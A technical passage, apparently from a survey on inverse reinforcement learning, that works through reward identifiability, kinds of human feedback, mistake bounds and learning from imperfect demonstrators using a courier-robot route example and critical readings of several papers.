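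An observer who can design the environment can avoid such duplicates. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study how much such an observer can learn about an unrestricted reward on states. In processes that never end, no experiment can determine the reward's scale, detect a constant added to it or rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it harmless, because it concerns only how the reward is written.

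They call the rest experimental unidentifiability. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps the agent also gets a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of those paths. A second maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding. A third shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

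If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, Amin and Singh's procedure removes all of the experimental ambiguity:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in its own state for ever and moving to the partner. Its choice reveals the better state of each pair. One experiment handles all the pairs at once and halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.
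2. In every other state s, let the agent choose between staying for ever and a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state for good with probability α and to the best state for good with probability 1 − α. If the agent stays, then R(s) ≥ αR_min + (1 − α)R_max.
3. Adjust α separately for each state by binary search until the agent is close to indifferent.

Suppose the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. If an agent is indifferent between state s and a gamble that gives the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise, then R(s) = 1 − α. The number of experiments needed grows in proportion to log(n/ε), where n is the number of states and ε is the largest error allowed in any state's reward. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, 20 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six to test gambles. Each gamble still restricts the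 reward to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, but the observer can choose α so that the boundary halves the range of rewards still possible for s.

Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed list of environments. This observer chooses greedily, each time taking the environment that guarantees removing the most volume from the set of consistent rewards. If the best strategy guarantees removing a certain volume with m environments, the greedy method comes within δ of that volume after m ln(V/δ) environments, where V is the starting volume. Amin and Singh describe this as slightly more than m, but the factor ln(V/δ) can be large when there are many unknowns. For example, narrowing each of 100 rewards to a tenth of its range leaves 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the starting volume, and if δ equals that remaining volume, the factor is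 about 230.

The greedy method did much better than this in their test. An agent lived on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five cells and 0 elsewhere, and the observer could only decide where to put walls. The error was the largest mistake about any cell's reward. The lowest error from a single maze, across 100 mazes and ten settings of the rule for selecting a reward, was above 5. After 25 mazes, greedy selection had reduced the error to 0.27. The better of two random methods had stopped improving at 0.97, a level greedy selection reached after 16 mazes.

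### Known payments

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the person's own reward stays the same across tasks, but each task adds a reward that the observer knows and can use.

Suppose the courier's true weights are (3, 1), measured in credits, and the dispatcher can add fines and bonuses. The robot stays on C until the fine for a stretch of park reaches 2.5 credits, and then changes to B. If the dispatcher pays a bonus for the park instead, the robot changes to D when the bonus reaches 2 credits. At each of these points two routes tie, so the observer gets two equations:

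w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 and w₁ − w₂ = 2.

Their only solution is (3, 1), so the observer has found the weights exactly, including their scale, using only the first depot. A known payment r makes this possible by changing the constraint to (w + r)·v ≥ 0, whose boundary no longer passes through the origin. The consistent weights therefore need not form a cone. The observer can also exclude the zero vector, because a robot with no preferences of its own would leave C at the smallest fine.

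The observer can't use payments to learn anything about the lineality space, since the weights in it don't affect any choice. In a fixed environment, the observer can find everything outside that space, though less accurately if the options hardly differ in some direction. If the observer can also choose the environment, two actions in each state are enough, staying there forever or moving to a reference state with a reward of 0. A binary search over the payments then finds all the other rewards simultaneously. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations bring every error below 0.01, however many states there are.

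### How often a learner can be wrong

An assistant usually cannot choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also covers this case, and allows any sequence of tasks, including the worst one for the learner. In each task the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's return is more than ε below the best possible, the person is surprised and demonstrates an optimal policy. Otherwise the person does nothing.

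The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights it still considers possible and plans with its centre c. Suppose it makes a mistake. Let x be the feature totals of its proposal, x\* those of the person's policy, and r the known payments. The person's policy is better by more than ε under the true weights w\*, but the learner's looked at least as good under c:

(w\* + r)·(x\* − x) > ε  and  (c + r)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0.

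Subtracting the second from the first gives (w\* − c)·(x\* − x) > ε. The true weights therefore lie on a known side of a plane through c, so the learner can discard the other half of the ellipsoid and draw the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. With k weights, the new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(k+1))) times the old one, which is about 85% for two weights and 98% for 24.

This can't go on for ever, because no cut removes weights very close to w\*. Suppose every weight is between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of each policy's feature totals add up to at most 1. Then any discarded vector differs from w\* by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. Comparing the first ellipsoid with the smallest one possible gives a limit on the number of mistakes:

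2k(k + 1) ln(4√k / ε).

For two weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes. For 24 weights, it is about 6,300. The limit doesn't depend on the number of policies or tasks.

In the worst case, any learner's number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to k log(1/ε). The proof uses tasks that each depend on a single weight, with a reward chosen to make the best action change at the midpoint of that weight's remaining range, so the learner is wrong about half the time. The upper bound is larger than this lower bound by roughly a factor of k.

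If the person can show only single trajectories instead of whole policies, the demonstration should begin in the state where the learner went wrong, because one from the initial state might never reach it. The learner also has to average several demonstrations before each cut, and the bound grows to roughly k²/ε².

Several papers from 2026 bound the total loss instead of the number of mistakes. The learner in these papers sees the expert's choice after every task, so nobody has to judge its proposals. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose total loss is at most about 21k, even over infinitely many tasks, if the weights and feature totals are vectors of length at most 1. The method uses the same cut through the current estimate but keeps no ellipsoid. After each task it moves the estimate towards what the expert preferred,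 taking shorter steps along directions it has already learned about. An AI system called Cogentic produced the main proof, and the human researchers checked it.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowers the growth of the expected total to √k, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. But Sakaue's constant is 2²¹, which he didn't try to make small, so his guarantee as stated is better than the one from Cai and colleagues only above about ten billion features. Nobody has shown that his method runs in a reasonable time.

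A finite total loss still allows infinitely many mistakes, because later tasks can offer options that differ by less and less. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that the mistakes eventually stop when the options are integer points and some further conditions hold. The courier's parcel and park counts are integers, so if they have an upper limit, only finitely many difference vectors exist, and only finitely many planes can separate one choice from another.

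### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

People can also convey their preferences without demonstrating a whole task. Larian and colleagues study three such kinds of feedback, and treat each as a choice between two trajectories. Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted feature totals of trajectory ξ. If the person prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻ and never errs, the observer gets the half-space

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

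- In a comparison, the person chooses between any two trajectories.
- In a correction, the person improves a trajectory that the robot has produced. Both versions start in the same state.
- In an emergency stop, the person halts the robot. Larian and colleagues read this as a preference for staying in the current state for ever over continuing as planned.

This reading of an emergency stop can infer a stronger preference than the person had. In Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid, suppose a person halts the agent in the top right corner as it sets off towards the grey cell. With γ = 0.9, staying there for ever collects a discounted total of 10 units of white, whereas the shortcut collects 1.81 of white and 0.9 of grey, so the stop implies w_grey ≤ 9.1 w_white. If white cells carry a penalty, the observer concludes that grey is at least 9.1 times as bad. A person who only wanted the agent to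 take the detour would have meant that grey is worse than white by a much smaller factor.

Larian and colleagues compared the kinds of feedback on one small grid with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 random queries of each kind, repeated this 100 times, and measured how much of the disk of possible weights remained consistent with the feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest region for every number of queries. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge, because it gives an inequality for every rejected action in every state it visits, while each of the other queries gives only one inequality. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after about 15 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off while the remaining regions were still wide. The inequality from a stop, for example, can only involve the features of states on the robot's own trajectory.

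With unlimited queries, comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but this didn't happen at any budget they tested. Demonstrations leave a larger region than unlimited comparisons because they show which option is best but don't rank the others. The courier's routes show how much a full ranking can add. Under the weights (3, 1), routes C, D, B, E and A return 14, 10, 9, 8 and 0. The choice of C leaves a cone of 71.6°. Learning that D beats B adds the constraint 4w₂ ≥ w₁, and learning that B beats E adds w₁ ≥ 2w₂. The remaining weights run from (4, 1) to (2, 1), a span of 12.5°.

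Larian and colleagues claim to prove that unlimited comparisons always leave a strictly smaller region than unlimited demonstrations. To get "strictly", they assume in their appendix that some comparison cuts off part of the region that demonstrations leave, which is nearly the claim itself. Even the weaker claim, that the region is never larger, fails when routes tie. Under the weights (2, −1), B and C tie, and an observer who sees the robot take both is left with a single ray. The comparisons in the proposition include only strict preferences, so they omit the tie between B and C and leave a cone of 45°. The weaker claim holds if people can also report indifference.

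### Spans and cones

Their theorem on environments concerns the span of an environment's feature differences, meaning all the directions in which its trajectories can differ. Suppose two environments share their features and true weights w\*, and the second has a feature difference outside the first's span. Then some weight vector fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not all the feedback from the second.

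The proof takes a direction u that is perpendicular to every feature difference in the first environment but not to every one in the second. Adding any multiple of u to w\* changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses a comparison in the second. For example, the observer might include toll bridges as a feature when none of the first depot's routes crosses one. Demonstrations and comparisons from the first depot then don't constrain the weight on tolls, but data from a second depot with a toll bridge can.

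So the theorem covers only ambiguity in the first environment's lineality space. It may not cover the example Larian and colleagues use to illustrate it. They draw the cones of two small grids with white and grey cells, and the first grid's cone lies strictly inside the second's. If the observer learns from the first grid, the theorem can't apply, because its conclusion would contradict the drawing. If the observer learns from the second, the theorem requires that grid's feature differences to lie on a single line and its cone to contain a whole line.

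This is unlikely in such a grid. An agent that wanders forever collects a total of 1/(1 − γ) across the two colours, and an agent that ends the episode collects less. If both colours occur outside the terminal cell, wandering agents can also collect them in different proportions. These differences point in two independent directions, so they span the plane in either grid. The example therefore shows that two environments can have the same span and different cones, which the theorem doesn't cover.

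Two environments can have feature differences with the same span and still give different cones, as the two depots show. The feature differences at each depot span the plane, but C's cone covers 71.6° and H's covers 63.4°, and neither contains the other. The cones still differ when the observer sees full rankings. Under weights (3, 1), ranking all the routes leaves 45° at the second depot and 12.5° at the first. An observer who wants to know whether another environment will help therefore has to compare the cones, not just the spans.

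Larian and colleagues also drew the cones for 200 random grids of six cells. Some cones were thin wedges and others were much wider. The wide ones typically came from grids with more grey cells.

### Teaching across 50 environments

Larian and colleagues turn these ideas into a teaching method, HSCOT, which extends Brown and Niekum's SCOT to several environments. The constraints to cover are now all the distinct ones that feedback in the training environments could give. HSCOT first picks environments greedily until together they offer all these constraints, then picks feedback within those environments in the same way.

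The experiments used 50 grids of 6 by 6 cells and 50 small mazes with lava. The mazes had four features: distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava and a penalty per step. The researchers held out 10 of the 50 environments in each domain for testing and repeated the experiments with 10 random seeds. The baseline chose its queries at random under the same budget.

With HSCOT, the learner lost no return in the held-out grids with every kind of feedback, and almost none in the held-out mazes. Random queries led to larger losses in both domains. In the mazes, random emergency stops did better than random comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it enters the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch. Stops were still the weakest feedback for HSCOT, with an average loss of 0.188 in a set of 50 mazes mapped in the appendix, where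 every other kind left no loss.

HSCOT also covered all the constraints on the list, while random queries covered only a small fraction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because HSCOT runs until it has covered the list, so it reaches full coverage by design. The list also excludes duplicate constraints but keeps redundant ones, so queries can determine the whole cone without covering every constraint. At the first depot, for example, ruling out B and D covers only two of the four constraints but determines the whole cone.

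The number of environments that each method used differed less:

| Feedback | Grids, HSCOT | Grids, random | Mazes, HSCOT | Mazes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

These are averages out of 40 training environments (the caption of the original table gives 50, which includes the held-out ones). Five or six random queries spread evenly over 40 environments would reach about 5.2 of them, so the query budgets were probably small. A random teacher has little chance of finding the important constraints in so few queries. The held-out environments came from the same generator as the training ones, so the results don't show how well the learned weights would work in a different kind of environment.

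### Questions about invented trajectories

A person can also compare trajectories that don't occur in any environment, and Shi and Knox fit the weights by asking for such comparisons. At each step, their method computes a centre of the remaining weights, picks a plane through that centre and the origin, and constructs two trajectories whose feature difference is perpendicular to the plane. The person's answer removes the weights on one side of the plane.

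For the courier, the first question might be whether the person would prefer four parcels with six stretches of park to five parcels with none. The answer shows whether 6w₂ is above or below w₁, a boundary that splits C's cone into parts of 36.0° and 35.5°. Seven such questions would narrow the cone to about half a degree. The observer doesn't need a second depot, because they can choose questions that put the boundary wherever it is most useful.

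With k features, the method needs a number of questions proportional to k log(kR/ε), where R is the size of the box that initially holds the weights and ε is the error allowed. Shi and Knox take this bound from the theory of cutting-plane methods and report no experiments. The bound guarantees that the remaining region becomes too thin to hold a ball of radius ε. With three or more features, a thin region can still be wide, like the flat fan of weights in the level-crossing example. Shi and Knox don't specify which of the many planes through the origin and the centre to choose. If every question concerned only the trade-off between parcels and park, the volume would shrink as promised, but the observer would learn nothing about level crossings.

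Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict one another. Each plane passes through the interior of the remaining region, so some weights survive whichever answer the person gives. But this also means that after a wrong answer removes the true weights, no later answer will reveal the mistake.

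## When demonstrations are imperfect or only estimated

The cone at route C spans 71.6° only because C's totals, (4, 2), are exactly at a corner of the polygon. Suppose the robot intends to take C but takes E by mistake on one trip in four. Its average totals are then (3.5, 2), which lies inside the polygon, and the only weights that fit are (0, 0). A robot that always takes C would give the same result if its delivery log missed half a parcel per trip on average. An observer who finds only the zero vector can't tell whether the cause is the robot's mistakes, an inaccurate log or a missing feature.

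Watching the individual trips doesn't help, because a robot that takes both C and E can be optimal only if they have equal value. That requires w₁ = 0, and comparing C with B and D then requires w₂ = 0 too.

Errors can also put the estimate outside the polygon. If the log overcounts the park and gives C's totals as (4, 2.5), the inequalities hold for all weights between (1, 0) and (3, 4). This looks like an ordinary cone, but it wrongly rules out the possibility that the robot dislikes the park. The observer can notice that no policy achieves (4, 2.5) and replace it with the nearest achievable point, (3.75, 2.25). That point is on the side CD, where only nonnegative multiples of (1, 1) satisfy the inequalities.

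For a small error in a random direction, the angles at C give the odds. The polygon takes up 108.4° of the full turn around C, so 30.1% of errors land inside it and leave only zero. Another 50% land where the nearest achievable point is on a side, which leaves a single ray. Only the 19.9% that point into the normal cone lead back to C and preserve the cone. Recording more trips makes the error smaller but doesn't change these odds. (If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the polygon is thin and even a small error can cross it.)

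### Allowing a shortfall

The observer can make the condition less brittle by asking only that the demonstrated behaviour be nearly optimal. If μ_obs is the estimate of the robot's totals, the weights must satisfy

w·(μ − μ_obs) ≤ ε for every achievable μ.

In words, the best policy under w may return at most ε more than the demonstrated one. The number ε is called the slack.

The set of weights that pass is still convex, because each inequality keeps w on one side of a plane. But with positive slack the planes no longer pass through the origin, so in general the set isn't a cone. Take μ_obs = (3.5, 2) and ε = 0.5. Under the weights (1, 0), the robot's average return is 0.5 below C's, so these weights pass. The weights (10, 0) rank policies the same way, but the shortfall is 5, so they fail. The weights (−0.1, 0) pass because a robot with these weights would lose only 0.35 by behaving as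 observed, even though it should avoid delivering anything.

Any direction of w satisfies the tolerance ε if w is short enough, so the observer must fix the length of w for ε to be meaningful. When w has length 1, the shortfall is how much farther the polygon extends than μ_obs in the direction of w. The smallest shortfall is 0.354, the distance from μ_obs to the nearest side, CD. The table lists the directions that fit as angles from the parcel axis. The true cone runs from −26.6° to 45°.

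| Slack | Directions that fit | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.354 | None | |
| 0.354 | 45° | 0° |
| 0.4 | 36.9° to 46.1° | 9.2° |
| 0.5 | −28.1° to 48.4° | 76.5° |
| 1 | −43.1° to 60.4° | 103.5° |

Choosing the weights that need the least slack is a poor rule. Here it gives (1, 1)/√2, which is on the boundary of the true cone and makes C tie with D. Ties also occur in any number of dimensions when the estimate is inside the polytope, because the nearest boundary point is on a flat side and the weights perpendicular to that side make every point on it tie.

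A slack of 0.4 gives a range that looks precise but excludes (1, 0) and (3, 1), either of which could be the robot's true weights. The range doesn't contain the whole cone until the slack reaches 0.5, at which point it is just 4.9° too wide. The right slack is 0.5 because the robot takes E on a quarter of its trips, but an observer who has only the average totals doesn't know that.

### Checking one policy instead of all of them

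Checking only single deviations from the demonstrated policy, as Ng and Russell do, is not enough when the policy is allowed to be slightly suboptimal. If each deviation gains at most ε, a policy that deviates at every step can still gain up to ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε when γ = 0.9. The observer therefore has to compare the demonstrated policy with whole alternative policies, and there are far too many to list.

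*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) avoids the list by using a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a candidate w and either accepts it or returns an inequality that w violates and every valid weight vector satisfies. The oracle runs an ordinary planning algorithm once to find the best policy under w. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε, the oracle returns the inequality that compares the two. Otherwise no policy does, and the oracle accepts w. For the courier, the candidate (0, 1) makes D best, with a return of 4 against the expert's 2, so the oracle returns the inequality from D. The ellipsoid method can optimise over the whole set of valid weight vectors using only the oracle's answers. With several experts in different environments, each expert has its own slack, and w must pass every expert's test.

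Huang and colleagues mention another definition, in which the expert achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best return. This definition does give a cone, because multiplying w by a positive number multiplies both returns by that number. If the courier may fall 20% short, the cone spans 86.5° and contains all of C's cone. However, the percentage depends on where zero is set, so adding a fixed fee for every trip would make the same lost parcel a smaller percentage of the return. The definition also breaks down when returns are negative.

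Their agent picks the policy with the highest return under the worst weights in the set, rather than trying to find the weights themselves. They limit the weights to the range from −1 to 1. For the courier with ε = 0.5, the set contains the zero vector, so no policy can guarantee a return above 0. Only route A guarantees a return of 0, because some of the short vectors penalise parcels and others penalise the park, so the agent would choose A and deliver nothing. The framework also accepts inequalities from other sources, which can prevent this. If the dispatcher knows that C's return is at least 2, the short vectors are excluded and C becomes the safest choice.

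In their grid experiment, the expert worked on a 10-by-10 map with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 map with a fifth type. The expert's behaviour does not constrain the weight on the fifth terrain, so the worst case is a heavy penalty, and the agent avoided that terrain completely. It used the other terrains in roughly the same proportions as the expert. A second test used a cart balancing a pole, with two unfamiliar blocks on its track. When the agent had demonstrations only from an expert who had met one of the blocks, it kept away from both. When it also had demonstrations from an expert who had passed the other block safely, it moved further in that direction.

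### When the records leave out some actions

Slack allows for a demonstrator's errors, but an observer may also be unsure what the rejected actions would have led to. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies an observer who has only a fixed set of recordings. If nobody in the recordings ever tried an action in some state, no amount of data from the same source will reveal its consequences, so the exact set of consistent rewards is impossible to learn.

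Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli replace the true set of compatible rewards with two sets that the data can determine. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal whatever the untried actions do, and the outer set contains those that make it optimal under at least one possibility for what those actions do. The true set lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter pair is learnable.

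Suppose the courier's observer has complete records of A, B, C and E, but knows only that D delivers at most three parcels and has at most four stretches of park. C is certain to beat D for weights between (2, −1) and (2, 1), a span of 53.1°. If D might have as few parcels and as little park as A, comparing C with D rules out no further weights, and the outer cone spans 116.6°. The true cone, which spans 71.6°, lies between these two.

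With limited data, the consequences of recorded actions are uncertain too. One algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues allows for this by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one, so that with high probability the true set stays between them. It sorts candidate rewards into those that fit, those that don't and those for which there is too little data to tell. They suggest using it to check the output of other methods, and tried this on recordings of highway driving.

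If the observer has only recordings of a deterministic expert, every reward in the inner set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead to the same future as the expert's, in which case only the immediate rewards differ. The observer therefore can't be certain of any reward under which the expert gives up immediate reward to gain more later, which is a serious limitation because planning often involves such trade-offs. If the observer knows where a rejected action leads, and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action, the restriction no longer applies to that action.

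### Two bad drivers

Imperfect demonstrators can reveal more than a perfect one. Suppose no one has seen a driver take route C. One driver always takes B and another always takes D, and both have the same reward weights. A parcel is worth 1 credit and a stretch of park is worth x credits, where x is unknown but is in fact 0. The dispatcher knows that B's driver loses at most 1 credit per trip compared with the best route, and that D's driver loses at most 2.

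C returns 4 + 2x and B returns 3, so B's limit requires 1 + 2x ≤ 1, or x ≤ 0. D returns 2 + 4x, so its limit requires 2 − 2x ≤ 2, or x ≥ 0. Together, the limits imply that x = 0 and that C is the best route, although neither driver takes it. Watching a perfect driver take C would only have shown that x is between −½ and 1.

Kim and colleagues develop this idea for rewards on state-action pairs. Each demonstrator k has a declared level ε_k, an upper limit on how far its return falls below the best possible. A reward is consistent if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within that demonstrator's limit. As in their exact case, the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. Occupancy measures are also scaled to sum to 1, so no shortfall can exceed 1.

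All the limits fit into one linear program. The best return depends on the reward but not on the demonstrator, so all demonstrators can share one value function, and each new demonstrator adds only one inequality.

That inequality shrinks the set exactly when some reward still in the set makes the new demonstrator worse than its declared level. Otherwise, it leaves the set unchanged. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Let N be the number of state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators used, and let α be the share of the new demonstrator's time spent on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's level is below α/N, because a reward of 1/N on each of those N pairs and zero on the rest makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal but leaves the new one α/N short of optimal. If the earlier demonstrators used 100 pairs and the new one spends 30% of its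 time on others, its level must be below 0.003 for this condition to apply.

### How close the set comes to the truth

Kim and colleagues measure what remains by the largest amount that the truly optimal policy can fall short of the best return under any reward that fits the demonstrators. Two theorems bound this shortfall, and both assume that the declared levels are correct.

If a demonstrator, or a weighted average of demonstrators, behaves almost optimally, the mismatch is at most its level plus the sum of the absolute differences between its occupancy measure and the optimal one. The level of an average is the weighted average of the individual levels, and the average can't fall short of optimal by more than that. Switching from it to the optimal policy then changes the return by at most the sum of the differences, because no reward exceeds 1.

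The other theorem needs no demonstrator close to the optimum, and the two drivers show how it works. At x = 0 each driver has used up its allowance. Raising x benefits C more than B, which breaks B's limit, and lowering x hurts D more than C, which breaks D's. In general, suppose the optimal policy falls short by more than δ under some reward r̃. The theorem requires another reward r′ under which that policy is optimal, and a demonstrator whose shortfall under r′ is within δ of its declared level. If moving from r′ to r̃ increases the optimal policy's return by more than the demonstrator's, r̃ breaks that demonstrator's limit. If the observer can find such an r′ and demonstrator for every such r̃, the mismatch is at most δ. For positive δ, finitely many demonstrators are enough when the condition also covers rewards with a shortfall of exactly δ.

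With this normalisation, however, the mismatch has a lower bound. The rewards can sum to 1 and still be almost equal, and nearly equal rewards have the same effect here as short weight vectors did for the courier. Suppose the smallest declared level is 0.1. A reward of 0.28 for route D and 0.18 for each of the other four fits any demonstrators, because no choice of route can lose more than 0.1. Yet it makes D better than C. The same construction works in every environment, so the mismatch is at least the smallest declared level times the largest shortfall that any permitted reward gives the optimal policy. Except in trivial cases, the mismatch can be zero only if some declared level is zero, and if that level is correct, its demonstrator is optimal. The example with the two drivers avoided this bound only because it fixed the value of a parcel at 1 credit.

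The same problem weakens the advice to choose from the relative interior. Kim and colleagues prove that under a reward in the relative interior of the optimal policy's own set, the only optimal policies are those in the smallest face of the occupancy polytope containing that policy. But the observer has the demonstrators' set, whose interior can include a reward of 0.24 for D and 0.19 for the rest. Knowing that one demonstrator beats another by at least a certain margin is a better remedy, because it adds an inequality that nearly equal rewards can't satisfy.

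### When a declared level is wrong

All the guarantees depend on the declared levels. The driver example shows what happens when the dispatcher misjudges those levels. The true value of x is still 0, and the true losses are 1 and 2.

| Declared for B | Declared for D | Values of x that fit | Best route for these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | C |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 to 0.25 | C |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | −0.4 to −0.2 | C |
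| 0 | 4 | −0.75 to −0.5 | B |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | None | |

Levels that are too generous only widen the range. If both are slightly too strict, no value fits, and the dispatcher at least learns that something is wrong. It is more dangerous to be too strict about one driver and generous about the other. If the dispatcher assumes that B's driver is perfect and is lenient about D's, the limits are compatible but exclude the true value, and the new robot takes B.

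More demonstrators make this more likely, because every limit has to be correct. If each limit has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that 20 limits are all correct is about 36%.

It is also unclear how the observer would choose correct levels. A limit on lost return depends on the unknown reward, and its units depend on how the observer scales that reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may be unknown and suggest tuning them, starting with generous levels and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires an independent way to recognise good performance, which is often what the observer hoped to get from the reward.

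### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that move the agent from one cell to another. Each demonstrator ignored the portals it didn't know about. In one series, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the last demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal. The researchers compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which chooses the reward that makes all the recorded actions most probable. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

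| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Declared levels | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Declared levels | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more impressive because no demonstrator in it was close to optimal. However, these figures describe the one reward that the method selected, whereas the theorems bound the worst case. The method picks the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a deliberately poor baseline policy, and this choice may explain much of the result. Every demonstrator had the same declared level, 0.1, whether it knew one portal or all twenty, so the levels didn't distinguish better demonstrators from worse ones. The easy condition for shrinking the set can't have held, because a demonstrator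 that may start in any of 400 cells uses about 400 state-action pairs, which would require a level below 0.0025.

They also prove that maximum-entropy IRL can fail badly where their method doesn't. In their example, one demonstrator almost always chooses the better of two actions, and many others always choose the worse one. The others have a declared level of 1, which rules out nothing, so they don't affect the intersection, but they outweigh the good demonstrator in the likelihood. The proof assumes that maximum-entropy IRL treats even these demonstrators as somewhat more likely to choose well than badly. The example wouldn't apply to a method that could treat them as uninformative.

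A second experiment fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems written as a series of calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. In 63.7% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

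This result is weaker evidence about declared levels than it seems. The baseline in this experiment was the correct solution with every tool replaced by "unknown", the same word the demonstrators used for their mistakes. Subtracting the baseline's score from the demonstrators' therefore cancels the mistakes and leaves the lines they got right, an advantage that maximum entropy did not have.

### Mistakes whose frequency depends on their cost

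A limit on lost return allows any pattern of mistakes within that limit, and an observer who knows the pattern can learn much more about the weights. A common assumption is that the demonstrator maximises return plus the bonus for randomness mentioned earlier (entropy regularisation). For a single decision, the demonstrator then chooses route j with probability proportional to exp(w·μ(j)/λ), where λ sets the size of the bonus.

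With weights (1, 0) and λ = 1, the courier takes C on 60.4% of trips, B on 22.2%, D and E on 8.2% each, and A on 1.1%. The logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies gives the difference in return. Comparing C with B gives w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and comparing C with D gives 2w₁ − 2w₂ = 2, so the only solution is (1, 0). The cone's inequalities become equations because the observer now learns how much better C is, rather than only that it is better.

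Cao and colleagues prove the general result for rewards on state-action pairs. If a policy π gives every action a positive probability, it is optimal with the bonus exactly for the rewards

r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + λ log π(a | s),

where v is any function of the state. This differs from the earlier formula for an exactly optimal policy only in its last term, which used to be −c(s, a) for an unknown penalty. Now the frequency of each action determines its penalty, and only v remains free. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 unknowns, the policy supplies 300 equations, and 100 dimensions are left.

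These rewards form an affine family, a flat set that, like the line in the earlier example, generally doesn't contain the origin, because the zero reward fits only an agent that chooses uniformly at random. The set isn't a cone, because doubling the reward would make the agent more decisive and change the frequencies. Identifying the set requires knowing λ. An observer who doesn't know λ can't distinguish weights (1, 0) with λ = 1 from weights (2, 0) with λ = 2, so the scale is again undetermined.

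As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent makes fewer mistakes and the problem approaches the classical one. The equations are then hard to use, because they depend on the frequencies of rare actions. Even with λ = 1, the courier takes A only about once in 100 trips. If it never takes A in the demonstrations, the estimated logarithm of A's frequency is minus infinity.

The robot from the start of this section, which takes E on a quarter of its trips and never takes B or D, doesn't fit this model under any weights. A slack of 0.5 with weights of length 1 easily allows this behavior, because the slack limits only how much reward the robot's mistakes lose, not which mistakes it makes.
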